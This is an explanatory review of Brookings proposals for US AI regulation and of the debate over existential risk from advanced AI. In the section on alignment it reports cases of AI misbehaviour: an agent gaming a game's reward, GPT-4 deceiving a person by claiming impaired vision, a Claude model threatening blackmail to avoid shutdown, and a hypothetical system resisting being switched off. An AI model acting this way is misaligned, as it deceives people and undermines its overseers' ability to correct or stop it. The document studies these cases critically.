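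In their March 2026 Brookings reply to the White House framework, Wheeler and Bill Baer renewed the call for an agency and said it should do more than prevent harm. A few companies control the leading models, the cloud computing and the software that links applications to models, so other businesses can build only what those companies permit. Wheeler and Baer want access on fair and nondiscriminatory terms, a requirement similar to the net neutrality rule Wheeler championed at the FCC.

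### Kerry: a privacy law as the base

Kerry would start with a type of law that Congress had already spent years debating. His argument in *How privacy legislation can help address AI* (Kerry, 2023) comes down to this:

- Premise 1: Many of the AI systems that most affect people depend on personal data.
- Premise 2: A privacy law can limit how companies use that data and make them assess their algorithms.
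- Premise 3: A privacy bill had already come a long way through Congress, with support from both parties.
- Conclusion: Congress should pass it and use it as a baseline for AI rules.

The bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), passed a House committee by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022. It would have limited the collection, use and sharing of personal data to what was "necessary and proportionate" for providing a product or for other listed purposes. It would also have banned discriminatory uses of personal data.

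Section 207 of the bill would have required companies with at least $250 million in annual revenue and data from at least five million people or devices to produce an impact assessment of any algorithm that posed a "consequential risk of harm". The assessment would cover the algorithm's design, uses, training data, outputs and risks. The first would be due within two years, with another every year after that. Other companies would do a simpler evaluation of design and inputs. All of them would send their reports to the FTC, but they could choose whether to publish a summary.

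Kerry thought "consequential" was too vague and suggested tying it to people's "opportunities and economic, social, and personal well-being". The simpler evaluation applied only to companies that developed an algorithm, and he wanted it to cover companies that used someone else's. He would also have required companies to measure an algorithm's outputs before and after release, as users of Turner Lee's bias impact statement would do voluntarily. He wanted companies to tell the public how they used personal data in algorithmic decisions. He admitted that few people would read these disclosures, but said the FTC could act against a company that didn't do what it had said.

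One objection is that privacy law is the wrong tool for much of the harm. Stanford HAI's *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era* (2024) argues that existing and proposed privacy laws are insufficient even for AI's data problems, because mass data collection harms society in ways that individual rights can't fix. And a model that helps someone design a virus may not use anyone's personal data. Kerry conceded that privacy legislation can't solve every problem with AI, and claimed only that it would be a useful start. To limit the cost to small firms, he relied on the bill's lighter tier, and proposed adjusting it further to a company's size and the sensitivity of its data.

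His third premise looks weaker now than when he wrote it. In *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round* (Kerry, 2026), he explained that Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, never brought the 2022 bill to a vote because California's leaders objected to its partial preemption of state laws. A second bill failed in 2024. Its Republican sponsor had dropped the civil rights provision to satisfy her own party, and the bill lost support among Democrats and advocacy groups as a result.

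House Republicans wrote the 2026 bill, the SECURE Data Act, without Democrats. Kerry described its main provisions as close to the lowest common denominator of state privacy laws. Companies could collect whatever data was relevant to the purposes they disclosed, so a broadly written privacy policy would let them collect a great deal. Individuals could not sue, and the bill would broadly override state privacy laws. Kerry took a personal interest in a provision that would let companies comply by following approved codes of conduct. The idea comes from the Obama administration's privacy blueprint and resembles Wheeler's codes.

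The advocacy group EPIC went further in its *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*, telling Congress that weak rules with broad preemption are worse than no federal privacy law. Kerry called the draft an opening gambit that might still lead to a bargain, but he couldn't see where the political will would come from. With the FRONTIER Act advancing, a privacy bill no longer looks like the faster way to get AI rules.

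### MacCarthy: licenses for frontier models

MacCarthy's 2023 book *Regulating Digital Industries* proposed a dedicated regulator that would deal with competition, privacy and free speech together. That is close to Wheeler's agency. The plan that he and David Beier, an investment manager, published in July 2026 covers much less. The argument of *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) can be put this way:

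- Premise 1: Frontier AI could cause severe harm that would be hard to correct.
- Premise 2: Industry self-regulation is naive, and improvised decisions by the executive branch are unpredictable.
- Premise 3: International agreements seem years away.
- Conclusion: Congress must act first, with a law that requires independent audits and licenses.

Under Beier and MacCarthy's proposal, every frontier model would need a license from a government body designated by Congress. Approved outside auditors would check the model against standards set by a neutral technical agency such as NIST, which would consult industry, academics and civil society. The standards would cover only cybersecurity, biological risks and loss of human control. Serious violations could bring civil or criminal penalties. They also want Congress to restrict the president's use of export controls, which they accused the administration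 of using as a "kill switch" in a dispute over the models Mythos and Fable.

They described audits and licensing as an "emerging consensus". That is fair for audits, since Illinois already requires annual outside audits of large models, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Great American AI Act would require them nationally. The description is much less accurate for licensing, which Trump's June order rejects and which Trahan's office does not list among the draft's safety requirements.

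Wheeler's moat argument is the strongest objection to this plan. Beier and MacCarthy didn't answer it directly, but a law that covers only frontier models and three risks would spare most small companies. How many is unclear, because they rejected thresholds based on computing power as arbitrary without offering another definition of a frontier model. They also want the law to cover whoever provides a model to the public, so that developers and the companies that deploy their models can't blame each other. Without an exemption, the law might cover a start-up that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model.

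To prevent delays, they would treat an audit as approved after a set time. Federal merger review works in a similar way, since companies can generally complete a deal once a waiting period ends, unless the government asks for more information or goes to court. But if the AI regulator had too few staff, dangerous models could get licenses by default.

### West: the backlash

West's argument in Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) is about politics:

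- Premise 1: Americans in both parties distrust AI. In one 2025 survey, 72 percent of adults had concerns about it.
- Premise 2: The problems behind this distrust, such as biased facial recognition and data breaches, won't disappear because executives or officials dismiss them.
- Premise 3: With cars, television and the internet, the public demanded intervention as problems accumulated, and politicians usually responded.
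- Conclusion: A backlash will bring new regulation and could reverse many of the industry's recent gains.

He was writing in May 2025, when technology executives had just accompanied Trump to the Middle East and Altman had told Congress that regulation was unnecessary. He credited Wheeler's book *Techlash* with an earlier version of the prediction.

But backlash can be very slow and doesn't always produce a law. Americans have worried about online privacy for years, and Kerry's account shows how little Congress has done about it. West would presumably reply that politicians who dismiss the public's concerns lose credibility. His prediction is hard to disprove because he gave no dates. So far it has held up best in the states. Legislatures in 38 of them have adopted nearly 100 AI measures, according to Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*. Broad preemption could therefore undo much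 of what the backlash has achieved.

### How the four compare

| | Who writes the rules | Who enforces them | What triggers a duty | What happens to state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeler | Industry, civil society and government, subject to a new agency's approval | The new agency | Foreseeable harm from a product | Not discussed |
| Kerry | Congress, with guidance from the FTC and NIST | The FTC and state attorneys general, plus limited private lawsuits | Use of personal data, with extra duties for consequential decisions | Congress overrides many of them in return for strong protections |
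| Beier and MacCarthy | A technical agency such as NIST | A licensing body that relies on outside auditors | Providing a frontier model to the public | Congress overrides them only on biological weapons and cybersecurity |
| West | Policymakers, not specified further | Not specified | Documented harm and public anger | No proposal |

In an invented case, a company releases a general-purpose chatbot. A 14-year-old asks it how to lose weight quickly, follows its advice to stop eating for several days, and ends up in the hospital.

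Under Wheeler's plan, the company should have anticipated that children would ask such questions. If the agency already had a code on minors, it could penalize the company for violating it. Without a code, the family would have to sue. Just Security notes that chatbot makers in current lawsuits over suicide and violence deny owing a duty of care to users who seek therapy or clinical advice. A code could settle that question before a child is hurt, which is a good argument for Wheeler's agency.

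Under the privacy law Kerry wanted, the FTC would look at how the company had used the child's data and whether it had assessed the chatbot. With his amendments, the company would probably have had to test the chatbot's answers before and after release. The FTC could act if the company skipped the tests or misled the public about them. But a company that tested properly, reported a risk and released the chatbot anyway might not have broken the algorithm rules.

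Beier and MacCarthy's license would make no difference in a case of dangerous diet advice, because it addresses only the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. The family would have to rely on state tort and consumer protection law, which Beier and MacCarthy want to leave alone.

### Preemption

Trump's December order cites the cost to small firms as a reason for overriding state laws, since a start-up has more trouble than Google complying with 50 sets of rules. This argument is reasonable for privacy or hiring laws, which affect many businesses, but weak for state laws that apply only to a few large frontier developers.

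Just Security points out that "undue burden," a phrase in the White House framework, comes from constitutional cases on interstate commerce, in which courts weigh a law's burdens against its local benefits, but the framework mentions only the burdens. AI development, which states could not regulate, would also be hard to separate from AI use. A state law requiring companies to check training data for bias before releasing a model could count as regulating either one.

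Kerry has written the most about preemption. In a 2020 Brookings report, he and his co-authors proposed a "grand bargain" in which Congress would override many state privacy laws but give people strong protections, including some way to seek redress for serious injuries. He still thinks no comprehensive privacy bill can pass without such a bargain. It has become harder to strike because, by his count, 20 states have adopted comprehensive privacy laws since 2022, and their legislators won't want to weaken them. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, was once willing to accept a federal law at least as strong as his state's.

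Beier and MacCarthy would override less state law. They want federal law alone to govern biological weapons and cyberattack risks, and would leave the rest of the dispute for later. Loss of control is one of the three risks their license would cover, but they didn't list it as a subject for preemption, so a developer might face both a federal license and state rules on the same risk.

West mentioned the proposed ten-year moratorium only in passing, as one sign that technology companies faced fewer obstacles. Wheeler did not discuss preemption in his 2023 articles or in those he wrote with Levin and Baer, although he cited New York City's rules on AI in hiring as a way to reduce bias. If a state had stricter rules on chatbots and minors than the code of Wheeler's proposed agency, Congress or the courts would have to decide whether companies could ignore the state's rules.

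## How serious the risks of advanced AI are

The people who lead AI work at Brookings mostly treat the risks of AI as problems that companies and governments can measure and reduce. They have written much less about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. MacCarthy wrote about it in July 2025 and concluded that the danger was real but distant. The evidence on AI progress undermines two of his main reasons. In September 2026, after warnings from inside Anthropic, several Brookings scholars returned to the question, and Wheeler argued against leaving safety to the companies.

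### Risk as something to manage

Tabassi's AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, is a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. It defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. It divides the work into four functions:

- Govern: the organization decides who is responsible for AI risks, how much risk it will accept and who can stop a project.
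- Map: it describes what the system is for, where people will use it, whom it could affect and what could go wrong.
- Measure: it tests the system for those problems and keeps testing after release.
- Manage: it ranks the risks, then reduces, transfers, avoids or accepts each one, and prepares for failures.

A hospital might want software to choose patients for extra care. While mapping the risks, its staff might notice that the software predicts how much patients will cost rather than how sick they are. People who couldn't afford treatment in the past would look healthier than they are. The staff could measure the error by comparing the software's choices with medical records, and manage it by changing what the software predicts. Governing means somebody has the authority to stop using the software if the fix fails.

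This approach works best for harms that recur. The hospital can count its mistakes and do better next month, but nobody can estimate the chance of extinction from past cases or fix the mistake afterwards. A company's own tolerance for risk is also a poor guide when most of the people in danger have no say in the company. The framework does mention catastrophic risks and advises organizations to safely stop developing or using a system until they can manage them, but it lets the organization itself judge when that point has come.

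Tabassi discussed the limits of voluntary measures with Turner Lee in the Brookings podcast *Understanding Pope Leo’s AI encyclical* (2026). She called AI a governance problem entangled with technical problems, and said no technology is risk-free. The White House had released its June order on testing frontier models about 20 minutes before the recording. Because the testing was voluntary, Tabassi doubted that it had any "teeth" to stop a release. Her own framework is also voluntary, although a general guide for hospitals and banks probably needs less enforcement than a check on the most dangerous models.

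Turner Lee agreed with her about the order. She wanted somebody to check models that could become weapons, but saw a danger in letting the government alone oversee them. Her own fears were mostly about power. When she spoke of AI destroying the world as we know it, she meant that it could divide people and make them subjects of the technology.

### MacCarthy's case that the danger is distant

MacCarthy made his argument in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025). Its main steps are these:

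- Premise 1: Progress in AI has slowed.
- Premise 2: Current methods probably won't produce general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence.
- Premise 3: AI agents are far from being able to do AI research, so they can't yet improve themselves into superintelligence.
- Premise 4: Nobody has solved the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend and not merely what they specify.
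- Conclusion: The danger is real but distant, so policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent harms.

MacCarthy wrote that bigger models and more training data were bringing diminishing returns. OpenAI had downgraded its GPT-5 project to GPT-4.5, a "modest" improvement that still made up answers about 37 percent of the time. Giving models more time to compute before answering had helped, but mainly in mathematics, science, logic and coding, where a computer can check the answer during training.

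MacCarthy also rejected a popular analogy about exponential growth. If someone pours water into the empty bed of Lake Michigan and doubles the amount every 18 months, the lake still looks almost empty after 60 years but is full after about 85. He replied that exponential growth in a finite system has to stop. That is true, but it might not stop until AI has become dangerous.

Contrary to MacCarthy's claim, AI progress had not slowed. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) reported that this time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about an hour. In August 2025, a month after MacCarthy's essay, METR put OpenAI's GPT-5 at more than two hours. Most of the tasks involve software, so the results do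 fit his point that AI improves fastest where answers can be checked.

His claim about AI research was too strong even when he made it. In July 2025 he saw "not a shred of evidence" that agents were close to the level of an ordinary human technician. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had announced AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes programs, tests them and improves the best ones. It found a faster way to do a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time, though only by 1 percent.

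This does not prove that AI will soon improve itself without limit. People had to choose AlphaEvolve's problems and give it an automatic way to score its answers. Each improvement may also be harder to find than the last, and experiments need computers as well as ideas. But MacCarthy inferred that there was "plenty of time" to solve alignment because AI agents were weak, and they won't stay weak for long if the length of the tasks AI can do keeps doubling every seven months.

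#### Would general intelligence need a new method?

MacCarthy relied on a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence for the claim that current methods won't be enough to produce general intelligence. Of 475 researchers, 76 percent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. The association's report listed weaknesses in long-term planning, memory, causal reasoning and continual learning.

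The researchers may have been right, but their answer is little help in predicting how long general intelligence will take. Companies can add new methods to existing models, not just make them bigger. MacCarthy himself cited David Silver and Richard Sutton, who expect progress from agents that learn by interacting with their environment. If Silver and Sutton are right, companies can work now on what existing models lack.

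MacCarthy also used the philosopher Shannon Vallor's argument that general intelligence requires sentience. Language models can talk about pain but have nothing to feel it with. This is a weak argument about danger, because a system that breaks into a power grid does the same damage whether or not it feels anything, and none of his examples of misaligned AI depends on feelings.

#### The problem that remains

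Those examples are the strongest part of his essay. Developers trained an agent to collect points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to win the race, but it went in circles collecting points instead. Researchers told GPT-4 to hire a person to get it past a test that blocks automated programs, and it got the person's help by pretending to have impaired vision. In Anthropic's tests, a Claude model sometimes threatened to reveal a researcher's affair if he shut it down before it finished its tasks.

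MacCarthy thinks AI systems are tools without purposes of their own, but his argument for existential risk doesn't require them to have any. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, people tell a superintelligent system to make paper clips. It takes the resources it needs from other uses. When people try to switch it off, it resists, because being off would stop it from making paper clips. Survival helps the system carry out almost any instruction, even one that doesn't mention it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio considers this kind of subgoal the most dangerous.

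MacCarthy thought that failures of existing AI systems would stay within particular domains because the systems were narrow. That description fits a program that plays a racing game, but it was already doubtful for GPT-4, which could write code, hire people and lie to them.

### Should present harms still come first?

Some reasons for working on present harms hold no matter when superintelligence arrives or how dangerous it is. People have already lost jobs, loans or their liberty because of faulty systems, including Porcha Woodruff, who was wrongly arrested. The victims are identifiable, and agencies can often use existing law to help them.

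*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) goes further and describes talk of existential risk as a distraction from the economic and computing power that a few companies are accumulating. It ranks risks by how strong the evidence is and how easily people can act on them, and places observable harms, such as those to workers, at the first level. This is a sensible way to decide what to fix today, but it has a built-in bias against disasters that can happen only once, such as extinction, because nobody can act on them after they are observed.

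*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the opposing argument that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve serious attention. A 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 8 billion people, for example, amounts to 8 million expected deaths. The essay criticizes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop discussing AI doomsday because AI poses risks today, and asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk.

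MacCarthy would presumably answer that money and attention are limited. That is true of a congressional committee with time for one hearing, but less true of specialists, since a civil rights lawyer who drops a lending case would not be much help with alignment. The expected-death calculation also has two weaknesses: nobody knows the probability, and a large number of expected deaths doesn't show that any particular program would prevent them.

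Timing matters most for research that takes a long time. Suppose that solving alignment takes 15 years. If dangerous AI is 40 years away, researchers can wait 25 years to start, but if it is 10 years away, they are already 5 years late. MacCarthy quoted a remark, attributed to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, that compares worrying about existential risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison fails if the work has to start long before the danger arrives. But MacCarthy did want alignment research to continue, and he thought that fixing misalignment in today's models might help with later ones.

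It is unclear whether he still thinks the existential danger is distant. In July 2026, Beier and MacCarthy urged Congress to act swiftly on a federal AI governance law, arguing that only legislation could restore Americans' trust in AI. Wanting such a law soon is compatible with thinking the danger is distant.

### The debate of autumn 2026

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as Franzen reported in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then personally estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies and countries to cooperate in pacing frontier AI and to let in more outside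 observers. In the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026), experts assessed new commitments by leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. Franzen was more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

Brookings published *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* (2026), a collection by scholars from across the institution. West also hosted Wheeler and William Galston, a political theorist at Brookings, on the *TechTank* podcast episode *Weighing the existential risks of AI and the proposals to prevent them* (2026), where they discussed current proposals on AI safety. Company staff's warnings of extinction could add to the public backlash that West predicted in 2025.

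A year earlier, Galston (2025), in *AI Doomsayer*, described admirers of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has studied AI for decades, meeting every week to read his essays as if at a Bible study. In a line above the column, the *Wall Street Journal* acknowledged that AI carries risks but called some critics' alarmism excessive. The comparison with religion may explain why the group is so committed, but it doesn't show whether the group is wrong, and it doesn't answer MacCarthy's point that the alignment problem is unsolved.

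#### Slowing down and competition with China

In Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), Tabassi and her Brookings colleague Kyle Chan discussed runaway AI, government regulation and the technology race between the United States and China with the host, Thomas Wright. They also discussed whether existential fears were overshadowing immediate threats. Tabassi had complained in the June podcast that the idea of "winning the race" dominated American discussions of AI. She hoped people would also ask what AI would do for the public.

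The answer to the episode's title question depends partly on what people fear. A pause by American companies alone could make things worse if the main danger is that China gets powerful AI first. But if the main danger is that nobody can control such a system, building it first gives a country no advantage worth having. Both dangers could be real to some degree, so a slowdown would be much easier to defend if China joined it and each side could check what the other was doing.

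### Wheeler against self-regulation

In the September debate, Wheeler focused on who makes the decisions. *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Wheeler, 2026) evaluated efforts to regulate frontier AI and argued for ensuring that companies' decisions serve the public interest. He and Baer had stated the underlying idea, that "power does not regulate itself," in their March article for Brookings.

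Existential risk makes this argument stronger. The prospect of paying damages after an ordinary accident gives a company a reason to be careful, but it can't deter a company from risking human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. A company that delays a model for safety also bears the cost alone, while everyone shares the benefit and its competitors can use the delay to catch up.

In October, Wheeler explained in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the pact President Trump had announced lets AI companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could therefore keep its word while leaving its most dangerous work outside that oversight. And if a pact binds companies only morally, regulators and courts have nothing to enforce when one breaks its promise.

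A voluntary pact still has some value. Companies can agree to one much faster than Congress can pass a law, and each may be more willing to slow down if its rivals promise to do the same. But a company that suspects a competitor of cheating has a strong reason to cheat too, so a pact needs inspections most when companies no longer trust one another.

The same issue had come up at the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body led by the United States, and Altman told the leaders not to cede their responsibilities to companies like his. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer, provided that governments and civil society also take part and someone enforces the standards.

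The commentary bases its proposal on international standards in finance. Countries that ignore the Financial Action Task Force's rules against money laundering risk being blacklisted, and national regulators enforce the international Basel III rules on bank capital. (The commentary says the G7 created the Basel Committee after the 2008 crisis, but central bankers from a larger group of countries founded it in 1974.) These examples show that international standards can have force without a world regulator. But the standards it proposes for AI mostly concern competition, such as access to computing power and connections for application developers, and would do little about an AI model that escapes human control.

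### Checking models across borders

Enforceable standards need someone who can tell whether a model meets them. In the United States, that job falls mainly to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. It works through voluntary agreements with developers, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. Outside auditors can often test only what a company lets them see because, the same source notes, they depend on data and computing power that the company controls.

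Kerry works on the international side of this problem through the Forum for Cooperation on AI, which Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank in Brussels, started in 2020. The forum holds regular discussions between experts and officials from Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It looks for ways to make their rules compatible, develop common standards and do research together. The forum doesn't make rules itself, so its usefulness depends on officials taking its ideas back to their governments.

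In August 2026, Tanner and colleagues reported on a dialogue whose participants generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators in addition to the government AI safety institutes. The report also described China's ambition to build alternative institutions for governing AI. If China succeeds, it and the United States could end up with separate tests and little reason to trust each other's results.

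Kerry and Tabassi continued this work with Brooke Tanner, Andrea Renda and Andrew Wyckoff in *How are countries evaluating AI models?*, which Brookings published on October 16. How countries evaluate models has practical consequences for any slowdown. If one country checks whether a model can help build a biological weapon and another checks only whether it gives accurate answers, the first learns almost nothing about the danger from a pass in the second. Even identical tests would not be enough if one government could delay a release and the other could only ask the company to wait.
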